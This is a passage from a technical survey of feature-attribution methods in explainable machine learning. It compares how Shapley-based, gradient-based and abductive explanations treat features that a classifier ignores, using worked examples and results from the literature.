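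Shapley's axioms don't carry over easily to this setting. Datta and colleagues prove that any influence measure that satisfies the dummy axiom, additivity and symmetry gives every feature a score of zero in every dataset. Symmetry here means that renaming the features or their values doesn't change the scores.

The problem appears with just two binary features, x1 and x2. Feature 1 is a dummy for the classifier that returns 1 when x2 = 0, so its influence there is zero. This classifier is the sum of one that returns 1 only at (0,0) and one that returns 1 only at (1,0). Swapping the names of feature 1's values turns one into the other, so by symmetry feature 1 has the same influence on both. By additivity the two influences sum to zero, so each is zero. The same argument works for (0,1) and (1,1). Every classifier is a sum of classifiers that return 1 at a single input, so feature 1 has no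 influence on any classifier, even exclusive-or, where changing feature 1 always changes the output.

This result doesn't apply to the Shapley value, which doesn't treat a feature's presence and absence as interchangeable. Similarly, it doesn't apply to explanations of a single prediction, because they give the instance's own values a special role. Datta and colleagues note that the impossibility also disappears if one measures the influence of a particular value, such as "female" for gender.

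For the influence of whole features, they replaced additivity with an axiom called disjoint union. Let W be the inputs in the dataset with class 1 and L those with class 0. If we split L into two parts, the influence of a feature on W and L must equal its influence on W and the first part plus its influence on W and the second. The same must hold if we split W. Datta and colleagues prove that the only measures that satisfy the dummy axiom, symmetry and disjoint union are multiples of

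χᵢ = Σ |f(a′) − f(a)|

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of inputs a and a′ in B that differ only in feature i.

We can split W and L repeatedly until each piece contains one input of class 1 and one of class 0. If the two inputs differ in any feature besides i, i is a dummy in that piece and contributes zero. If they differ only in i, symmetry gives every such piece the same contribution. The influence of a feature is therefore proportional to the number of its witness pairs in the dataset.

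For the four-feature classifier, with all sixteen inputs in the dataset, χ is 6, 2, 6 and 14. Dividing by sixteen gives 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 7/8, the same influences as before. Because χ uses absolute values, positive and negative effects can't cancel, so a feature scores zero exactly when it is a dummy in the dataset. A feature can have a Shapley value of zero without being a null player.

Datta and colleagues tested their measure on Google's display ads. They simulated 1,200 users, covering all twelve possible profiles of gender, age and language, and collected 32,451 ads. To score features for individual ads, they replaced the class with how often each profile saw the ad. Among the 55 most common ads, the highest score was 0.167, for the influence of language on a Spanish-language ad, and the lowest was 0.0055. So no feature was a dummy for any of these ads, though some presumably had no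 effect on some of them. The dummy axiom applies only when the counts for different profiles are exactly equal, and chance alone makes them differ.

The opposite problem arises when researchers can't choose the profiles. In many real datasets, no two inputs differ in only one feature, so every feature scores zero.

### Measures without a dummy axiom

Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick encountered this problem with 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2019). Each photograph has 2,304 pixels, and no two photographs differ in only one pixel, so the 2015 measure gives every pixel zero. Sliwinski and colleagues wanted a measure that would explain a single prediction from the labelled data, without querying the classifier.

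Their six axioms don't include a dummy axiom. Four of them require that the scores stay the same if one shifts all the data by a fixed amount, stay the same if one swaps the two labels, rotate or reflect when the data do, and vary continuously with the data. The other two are:

- Monotonicity: if an added point has a higher value of feature i than the instance, it can't lower the score of i if it has the instance's label, and can't raise it otherwise.
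- Non-bias: if every label except the instance's is a fair coin flip, each feature's expected score is zero.

The measures that satisfy all six axioms have the form

φ(v) = Σ s(y) α(‖y − v‖) (y − v)

where the sum runs over the other points y in the dataset. Here s(y) is 1 if y has the same label as the instance v and −1 if not, ‖y − v‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, and α is any non-negative function. Points with the same label pull the scores towards themselves, and the others push them away.

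These measures can give a non-zero score to a feature the classifier ignores. Suppose the dataset contains only the instance (0,0) and the point (1,1), which has a different label. The two features have equal values at both points, so the data could be the same whether the classifier uses the first, the second or both. In each case, both features score −α(√2).

The 2015 dummy axiom would give both features zero here, since no two points differ in only one feature. But if the data is rotated by 45 degrees, the two points differ in a single feature, which separates the two labels. The rotation axiom requires the scores to rotate with the data, so they would stay zero. A measure that obeys both axioms is therefore useless on a dataset of two points.

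Of the six axioms, non-bias is the closest to a dummy axiom, but it concerns statistical irrelevance and applies only when the labels are unrelated to every feature. Even then, it restricts only the average score over many random labellings.

Anyone who can query the classifier can get around sparse data. Sliwinski and colleagues describe Quantitative Input Influence, a 2016 method that replaces some of the instance's features with values from other data points and computes Shapley values from the effects. A functionally irrelevant feature is a null player in the game this defines. A drawback is that the classifier may have to label inputs that make no sense, such as a pregnant man.

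### Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, stated a dummy axiom for features without using coalitions. They compare the model's output at the instance v with its output at a baseline b, an input meant to represent the absence of information, such as a black image. They have two axioms with similar names:

- Sensitivity(a): if the instance and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero score.
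- Sensitivity(b): if the function the network computes doesn't depend on a feature, that feature must always score zero.

Sensitivity(b) applies when a feature is functionally irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Friedman called this axiom "Dummy" in 2004, in work on dividing costs.

In terms of witness pairs, Sensitivity(a) applies when the instance and the baseline are a witness pair for the feature, and Sensitivity(b) applies when the feature has no witness pairs. If the feature has witness pairs but the instance and the baseline are not one of them, neither axiom applies, so a method can satisfy both and give the feature any score, including zero.

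Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method called Integrated Gradients, which gives feature i the score

(vᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(v − b)) dt.

The formula adds up the derivative of the output with respect to feature i along a straight line from the baseline to the instance. If f doesn't depend on feature i, the derivative is zero everywhere, and so is the score. The method needs an output that varies smoothly, so people apply it to the probability of a class rather than to the predicted class.

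### Missingness is a different requirement

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP with an axiom, missingness, that is easy to confuse with the dummy axiom. They describe an instance by a simplified input, a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present. In a text, for example, a word might have a 1 if it appears and a 0 if it doesn't. An explanation gives each feature a score, and missingness requires that score to be zero for every feature whose entry is 0.

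Missingness therefore applies to features absent from the input, while the dummy axiom applies to features the model ignores. Suppose a spam filter is more likely to flag emails that don't contain the recipient's name. For an email without the name, missingness requires the name to score zero, even though the filter depends on it. If the email contains the word "Tuesday" and the filter ignores that word, the dummy axiom requires the word to score zero, but missingness doesn't constrain its score. In a loan application with every field filled in, all the entries are 1, so missingness has no effect.

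A method can thus satisfy missingness but break the dummy axiom. One example is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs. Lundberg and Lee list it among the existing methods that satisfy missingness, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that some of its rules can give a non-zero score to a feature the network doesn't depend on.

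Sarpong and Commey also state missingness differently, as the rule that a feature scores zero when it equals its baseline value. If absent features take their baseline values, such a feature is a null player, because adding it to a coalition changes nothing. It can still be functionally relevant, since the model's output might change a lot if the feature had a different value.

Lundberg and Lee didn't need a separate dummy axiom because their consistency property, together with symmetry and efficiency, gives every null player a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score can't fall if its contributions to all coalitions stay the same or rise. A feature's score therefore depends only on its own contributions, which is the condition Young used in 1985 instead of additivity.

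Lundberg and Lee call the symmetry axiom redundant in their setting, but their three properties as stated don't imply it. For example, a method that adds the present features in a fixed order and credits each with the change it causes satisfies all three properties, but its scores usually differ from the Shapley values.

### How the dummy axiom relates to the other axioms

Recent papers still use different names for the dummy axiom for features. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls it "Dummy", while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) calls it "Sensitivity". Sarpong and Commey list Sensitivity(b) separately from the null player axiom, for which they also use the name "Dummy".

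A method can satisfy all the other common axioms and still violate the dummy axiom. Equal division, for example, gives each of the n features the score (f(v) − f(b))/n. It satisfies all five axioms in the table below, but it gives a functionally irrelevant feature the same score as any other.

The dummy axiom doesn't imply any of these axioms either. The last column gives a method that satisfies the dummy axiom but violates the axiom in that row.

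| Axiom | Requirement | Method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | Non-zero score if the feature is the only difference between instance and baseline, and their outputs differ | The derivative of f at the instance |
| Implementation invariance | Same scores for any two models that compute the same function | 0 for irrelevant features; the model's number of parameters for the rest |
| Completeness | Scores add up to f(v) − f(b) | 0 for every feature |
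| Linearity | Scores for c·f + d·g are c times those for f plus d times those for g | 0 for irrelevant features, 1 for the rest |
| Symmetry | Equal scores for two interchangeable features that have equal values in the instance and in the baseline | Changing features from baseline to instance in a fixed order and crediting each with the change |

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example for the first row. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an instance of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, but the derivative at the instance is zero. This example contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who cite raw gradients as a method that satisfies Sensitivity(a).

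An example for the last row is the function x1 × x2, with baseline (0,0) and instance (1,1). Changing feature 1 first has no effect, so feature 2 gets all the credit, although the two features are interchangeable.

**Implementation invariance** can turn a weaker requirement, that any feature a model never reads gets a score of zero, into the dummy axiom. If a function doesn't depend on feature i, some model computes it without reading i, for instance by always putting in the same value. Feature i scores zero in that model, so an invariant method has to give it zero in every other model of the same function. Without invariance, the feature might still get a nonzero score when the model reads it and its effects cancel inside the network.

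Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), provided that features with the same value in the instance and the baseline score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues derive this by assigning the whole difference in output to the one feature that changed. Without the condition, a complete method could assign the whole difference to an unchanged feature and break Sensitivity(a). Dividing the difference equally among the features would still satisfy Sensitivity(a), because the changed feature would get a non-zero share.

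Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and the dummy axiom together fix every score for a model that depends on one feature. That feature gets f(v) − f(b) and the others get zero. Neither axiom does this alone. Adding linearity to the two axioms fixes the scores for every linear model, where a feature with weight c gets c(vᵢ − bᵢ).

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that small changes to these axioms can make them contradict each other. If the scores had to add up to f(v) instead of f(v) − f(b), the scores for a model that always returns 5 would have to add up to 5, but all its features are irrelevant, so each must score zero.

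A local dummy axiom leads to a contradiction too. It would require a feature to score zero whenever it makes no difference near the instance. Take a model that returns 1 if x1 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, with baseline (−1,−1) and instance (5,5). Small changes to the instance don't change the output, so both features would score zero, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

**Symmetry** causes a similar conflict if it ignores the features' values. Consider a model that counts how many of its two features are at least 0, with baseline (−1,−1) and instance (1,−1). Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom give feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0. But the features are interchangeable in the model, so a symmetry axiom that ignored their values would give each a score of 1/2. The axiom in the table avoids this conflict because it applies only when the two features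 have equal values.

Methods that satisfy all these axioms can still assign zero to different features. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0,0) and instance (1,3). Along the straight line between these points, x1 is the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. Both methods satisfy the dummy axiom, but it doesn't constrain either score here because the function depends on both features.

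## How the choice of value function decides which features count as dummies, 2020 to 2021

The Shapley values in that comparison come from a game that fills in missing features with baseline values. Other games fill them in differently. Starting in 2019, a series of papers showed that this choice can determine whether a feature the classifier ignores is a null player, but they reached different conclusions about which choice is right.

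### Three value functions

Let v be the instance, S a coalition and X an input drawn at random from the data. Write f(v_S; b) for the output when the features in S take their values from v and the rest take theirs from another input, b. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare three value functions:

- Conditional expectation: w(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = v_S], the average output over inputs that agree with the instance on S.
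- Interventional expectation: w(S) = E[f(v_S; X)], the average output when the features outside S come from a random input, whether or not that input agrees with the instance on S.
- Baseline: w(S) = f(v_S; b), the output when the features outside S come from one fixed input b.

Suppose the instance is a 19-year-old loan applicant and the coalition contains only age. The conditional game averages the model's output over 19-year-old applicants, few of whom have mortgages. The interventional game keeps the age at 19 but takes the mortgage, income and job from applicants of any age. The baseline game takes those three values from a single applicant.

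Some authors call conditional expectations "observational" or "on-manifold", and interventional ones "marginal" or "off-manifold". The two are equal if the features are statistically independent, because knowing an applicant's age then gives no information about the applicant's other features. The dispute is therefore about features that depend on one another.

### Which games ignore an irrelevant feature

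Suppose feature i is functionally irrelevant, meaning that changing it alone never changes the output. In the baseline game, adding i to a coalition S only replaces bᵢ with vᵢ, so w(S ∪ {i}) = w(S) for every S, and i is a null player. The interventional game is an average of baseline games with randomly drawn baselines. Adding i changes nothing in any of them, so i is a null player in the interventional game too. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that an irrelevant feature scores zero whatever distribution the baselines come from.

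The proof fails for the conditional game because adding i to S also changes which inputs the average covers. They now have to agree with the instance on i as well. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example. The classifier returns x1 and ignores x2, but in the data x2 is always a copy of x1, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. At the instance (1,1), the coalitions have these values:

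| Coalition | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional game, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so either feature alone determines the output. Whichever feature joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. In the interventional game, fixing x2 leaves x1 random. Feature 1 adds 1/2 in both orders and feature 2 adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0.

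The Shapley value satisfies the null player axiom in both games. In the conditional game, feature 2 adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so it isn't a null player and the axiom doesn't require it to score zero. But the conditional scores violate the dummy axiom for features, because feature 2 gets a nonzero score even though f doesn't depend on x2.

In the conditional game, a feature that is statistically irrelevant to the output is a null player and scores zero, because learning its value never changes the average output. The copied feature x2 is functionally irrelevant but weakly relevant, so it can score 1/4.

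The conditional game can also give zero to features that the classifier depends on. If a classifier computes the exclusive-or of x1 and its copy x2, its output is 0 on all the data, so every coalition is worth 0 in the conditional game and both features are null players. In the interventional game at (1,1), each feature is worth 1/2 alone, but the two together are worth 0. Neither is a null player, but both still score zero because each contributes 1/2 when added first and -1/2 when added second.

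### How the baseline changes a score

In the baseline game, a feature's score can depend on the baseline even when the classifier and the instance stay the same. Take the four-feature classifier at (0,0,1,1), with (1,1,0,0) as the baseline. The instance and baseline differ in every feature, so each of the sixteen coalitions corresponds to a different input in the table of classes. The empty coalition corresponds to the baseline, which has class 1. Adding feature 2 gives (1,0,0,0), which has class 0, so feature 2 contributes −1. It contributes nothing to the other seven coalitions it can join. The empty coalition has a weight of 1/4, so feature 2 scores −1/4.

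If the baseline is (1,0,0,0) instead, feature 2 has the same value in the baseline and the instance, so it is a null player and scores zero. A zero score for one baseline doesn't prove that a feature is functionally irrelevant, although a non-zero score for any baseline proves that it is relevant. With binary features, a baseline that differs from the instance in every feature comes closest to a test of irrelevance, because every witness pair then appears in the game and the null players are exactly the functionally irrelevant features.

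Sundararajan and Najmi think being able to choose the baseline is useful. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can't become younger. Setting the baseline age to the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and leaves the explanation to things the applicant could change. They concede that sometimes no baseline stands out.

Merrick and Taly recommend choosing a group of baselines to suit the question. In one example, they explain why a model gave a rejected loan application a score of 0.28 for its risk of default. When they compare the application with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get an attribution of 0.00 to two decimal places. When they compare it with accepted applications only, the attributions are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A rejected applicant probably wants the second comparison, in which none of the three features looks irrelevant.

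### Arguments for being true to the model

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an axiom about irrelevant features should apply to the model's function f, and they show that conditional scores violate it in practice too. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional scores for the other seven weren't zero.

They also report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten features identical scores. After the noise, no two patients share a value for any feature, so any one feature identifies the patient. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be. This problem comes from estimating conditional expectations from limited data. The copied-feature example is more damaging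 because its distribution is known exactly.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline game and prove a uniqueness theorem for it, using axioms about f itself. Subject to some technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom for features and two further requirements. The first is that changing a feature's units must not change its score. The second is that raising a feature must not lower its score if the output never falls as that feature rises.

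Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional game with a causal argument. A person's age may affect their income, but someone using a loan program can enter a different age without changing the income entered. Only the program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the real features. Setting the inputs in S to the instance's values and leaving the others unchanged gives an average output of E[f(v_S; X)], which is the interventional expectation. Calculating it requires no causal knowledge about the world.

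Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but approximated them with interventional ones because the conditional ones were hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional expectations are the right quantity, and warn against trying to bring them closer to the conditional ones.

Merrick and Taly show how conditional scores can mislead someone checking for discrimination. In their example, a moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional scores are 0.05 for sex and 0.05 for lifting, while the interventional scores are 0.10 and 0. The conditional scores make it look as though the model uses lifting ability.

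### Arguments for being true to the data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) uses another fairness example to argue for conditional scores. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The new network's interventional score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed.

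If the other features reveal a person's sex, a model can stop using the sex column and still treat men and women as it did before. Two models that agree on every input that occurs have the same conditional scores, but their interventional scores can differ. In the copied-feature example, replacing the classifier x1 with x2 changes no prediction on the data, so the conditional scores stay at 1/4 each, but the interventional scores swap from 1/2 and 0 to 0 and 1/2.

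The two fairness examples are compatible. The hiring model uses sex directly, and the conditional scores give half the credit to a feature it never uses. The fine-tuned network depends much less on the sex column, but the interventional score doesn't show that the network's predictions are still much the same. An auditor would want to know about both problems, and I don't think conditional scores alone would be enough, because a non-zero conditional score for sex doesn't show whether a model uses sex directly or reconstructs it from other features.

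Conditional scores also carry information about the outcome itself if the model is accurate. Frye and colleagues prove that, as a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, the conditional value of a coalition approaches the true probability of the outcome given the coalition's features. They tested this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 game. The scores from these forests agreed with the original forest's conditional scores.

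### The cost of each choice

The interventional game queries the model on inputs that may be impossible. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that with census data the game can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, imagine a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third at random almost always breaks this rule. The training data does not contain such inputs, so the model's outputs on them may have little to do with the prediction being explained.

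In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye and colleagues tested interventional and conditional explanations on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Interventional explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional explanations failed far less often, but the researchers knew the true distribution, which they wouldn't know for real data.

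Impossible inputs can also help someone hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones an explanation tool feeds it, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

The proof that a functionally irrelevant feature scores zero still holds, because such a feature has no effect at impossible inputs either. But among the other features, one that matters only at impossible inputs can get a large score, and one that matters at realistic inputs can get a misleadingly small one.

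The conditional game avoids impossible inputs, but it requires an estimate of how the missing features are distributed for each of the 2^m coalitions. Its scores also depend on which features are included as players, even features the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a copy of an existing feature. Suppose A and B are independent fair coin flips and the classifier returns 1 if both are 1. At (1,1), each has a conditional score of 3/8. Adding a third feature, C, that always equals B changes the scores to 5/12 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. B loses more than half its score, and B and C together have less than B had alone, even though the classifier is the same.

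Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two games a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* describes the same trade-off as one between causality and cotenability (using only feature values that can occur together).

### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice of value function depends on what the explanation is for. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about any particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data. In the second case, they say, the dummy axiom for features isn't necessarily useful.

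The loan experiment used a logistic regression model to predict defaults. Each applicant's features were ranked by score and set to their average values one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what the score measures, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is better.

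Chen and colleagues' biological test is more informative. It used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional score, because the conditional score can credit a gene that the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one that the model does use.

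But an Elastic Net model, which spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with interventional scores. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. So even a biologist who can choose a different model may not need to give up the dummy axiom.

The conditional game can give a non-zero score to a feature that isn't an input to the model. Chen and colleagues used data from a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, its interventional score was zero, but its conditional score was non-zero and the other features' conditional scores fell. They suggest that conditional scores could help detect a model that uses other features as proxies for a sensitive one, though they note that a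 simple correlation analysis could also do this.

### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Neither game distinguishes causes from mere correlates in the world. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye and colleagues keep the conditional game but average contributions over only some of the orders in which features can join. If age is known to affect education, for example, age has to join before education. This restriction gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. In their census model, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it joined before features it helps predict, such as marital status and occupation.

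In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) change the value function instead. They define a coalition's value as the average output after an intervention in the world that sets the coalition's features to the instance's values, w(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = v_S)]. Unlike in the interventional game, the other features can respond. If someone could change the season, for example, the temperature would change too.

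Causal Shapley values can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores, if it affects a feature that the model uses. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. On a 13-degree day, the interventional scores are the same in autumn as in winter, though 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values give the season some of the credit, because it affects the temperature. An ignored feature that doesn't affect any feature the model uses has a causal score of zero, even if it is an effect of one or shares a hidden cause with one.

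The scores for a classifier that returns x1 and ignores its copy x2 depend heavily on the causal assumption. The table gives the scores at (1,1).

| Method | Why the features are equal | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Any reason | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | Any reason | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | x1 causes x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | x2 causes x1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Asymmetric | Common cause | 1/4 | 1/4 |
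| Causal | x1 causes x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal | x2 causes x1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal | Common cause | 1/2 | 0 |

When x2 causes x1, the asymmetric method gives all the credit to x2, which the classifier ignores, and none to x1, which it uses. Heskes and colleagues make a related criticism, that declaring a causal order can change the scores even when the causal effect is zero. For example, if the classifier computes the exclusive-or of two independent features and outputs 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If x1 is declared to come before x2, the asymmetric scores are 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.

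They also split each contribution into a direct effect, from replacing a random value of the feature with the instance's value, and an indirect effect, from the resulting change in the distribution of the other features. A functionally irrelevant feature always has a direct effect of zero. Interventional scores contain only direct effects, while conditional and causal scores can contain both. Reporting the two effects separately would preserve the dummy axiom for the direct effect and still show that a feature matters through other features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also proposes a decomposition to unify conditional and interventional scores.

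Researchers are still working on the causal approach, as in *cc-Shapley* (2026), subtitled *Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context*. The approach is hard to apply in practice because someone has to supply the causal knowledge. *shapr* (2025) describes software for R and Python that computes conditional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values. For asymmetric and causal values, users have to enter at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal values, they also have to state which groups of features are confounded, meaning that a hidden common cause affects them. Two analysts with the same model and data can therefore disagree about whether an unused feature should score zero if they make different causal assumptions.

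## Irrelevance to a single prediction: sufficient sets and Hamming distance, 2018 to 2026

The games described so far measure how much fixing a feature moves the model's output, usually on average over many inputs. Another line of research studies which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) dates this research to 2018, when it covered only Boolean classifiers. In 2019 researchers extended it to many other kinds of classifier by treating explanation as abduction, or reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. This research defines irrelevance to a single prediction without probabilities or a baseline.

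### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

A set of features is sufficient for the prediction at an instance v if every input that agrees with v on those features has the same class as v. In symbols, S is sufficient if

for all x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The set of all features is always sufficient, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature. The empty set is never sufficient, because f isn't constant. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, since any input that agrees with v on the larger set also agrees with v on the smaller one. Most of the proofs below rely on this property, called monotonicity.

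An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason or prime-implicant explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one of its features is dropped. The four-feature classifier has two abductive explanations at the instance (0,0,1,1), namely {1,4} and {3,4}. The class is 1 whenever x1 = 0 and x4 = 1, and also whenever x3 = 1 and x4 = 1. Every sufficient set must contain feature 4, because (0,0,1,0) has class 0, and at least one of features 1 and 3, because (1,0,0,1) has class 0. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, works through a decision tree with the same instance and explanations.

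Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. At (0,0,1,1), feature 4 is necessary, features 1 and 3 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) describes a film recommender that recommends a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85. The film's length and rating together guarantee the recommendation, and so do its length and year. The length is therefore necessary, and whether the film is historical is irrelevant.

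### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing their values can change the prediction. The nine inputs with class 0 differ from the instance (0,0,1,1) in the feature sets {4}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. Each of these sets contains {4} or {1,3}, so those two are the contrastive explanations at (0,0,1,1).

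Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A set S is sufficient exactly when no change to the features outside S can alter the class, so S must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Such a set is called a hitting set. The abductive explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones. In the example, a hitting set needs feature 4 to hit {4}, and feature 1 or 3 to hit {1,3}.

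Conversely, changing a set of features can alter the class exactly when the remaining features aren't sufficient for it, so the set must include at least one feature from every abductive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

It follows that the two kinds of explanation involve the same features. Suppose i belongs to an abductive explanation S. Without i, S is no longer sufficient, so the remaining features include none from some contrastive explanation C. S itself shares a feature with C, so that feature must be i. The same argument works in the other direction. So if a feature is in no minimal set that guarantees the prediction, it is also in no minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction.

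### Local and functional irrelevance

A feature is locally irrelevant exactly when removing it from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set. A relevant feature fails this condition because it belongs to some abductive explanation, which is no longer sufficient without it. Conversely, suppose a set S is sufficient but S without feature i is not. Removing features from S for as long as it stays sufficient leaves an abductive explanation. If that explanation did not include i, it would lie within S without i, which would then be sufficient by monotonicity, a contradiction. So the explanation includes i, and i is relevant. The condition has the same form as the definition of a null player, with sufficiency in place of a coalition's value.

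A feature is locally irrelevant at every instance exactly when it is functionally irrelevant. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove this using the fact that a feature is necessary at an instance exactly when changing that feature alone can change the class. If i is functionally relevant, it has a witness pair, and it is necessary at both inputs in the pair. Conversely, if i belongs to an abductive explanation S at some instance v, then S without i isn't sufficient, so some input x agrees with v on the rest of S but has a different class. Changing feature i in x to its value in v gives an input that agrees with v on all of S and therefore has v's class. This input differs from x only in i, so the two form a witness pair.

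In the four-feature classifier, feature 2 is functionally relevant but locally irrelevant at ten of the sixteen inputs. It is locally relevant at the other six, but necessary at only two of them, (1,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0). Capdevielle and Cifuentes score each feature by the number of inputs at which it is necessary. The four features score 6, 2, 6 and 14, the same as under the 2015 measure of Datta and colleagues. The two measures always agree when features are binary, because for each input and each feature, exactly one other input differs in that feature alone.

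### A formula that every feature satisfies

Huang and Marques-Silva also offer a formula, numbered 15 in their paper, to express what it means for a feature p to be irrelevant. It says that for every abductive explanation S, every value u of feature p and every input x,

if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and xₚ = u, then f(x) = f(v).

Every feature satisfies this formula, whether or not it is irrelevant. The values of the features in S already guarantee the class, so adding a condition on x can't change it. If p is in S and u differs from vₚ, the formula's conditions require xₚ to have two values at once. No input can meet them, so the formula is vacuously true. For example, with feature 4 and the explanation {1,4}, setting u = 0 requires x4 to be both 1 and 0.

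Removing p from S before fixing the features corrects the formula. For feature 4 and S = {1,4}, the corrected formula fixes only x1 = 0 and lets x4 be 0, so feature 4 violates it at (0,0,1,0). Feature 2 still satisfies it. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's theorems, because they use the definition based on abductive explanations.

A locally irrelevant feature can still matter after other features change, so the paper's phrase "absolutely unimportant for the prediction" is too strong. Feature 2 is irrelevant at (0,0,1,1), but if features 1, 3 and 4 change, the class becomes 0, and changing feature 2 as well brings it back to 1. Local irrelevance guarantees only that feature 2 isn't needed to keep the prediction or to change it with a minimal set of changes. SHAP scores also depend on such distant inputs, so they can be non-zero for a locally irrelevant feature.

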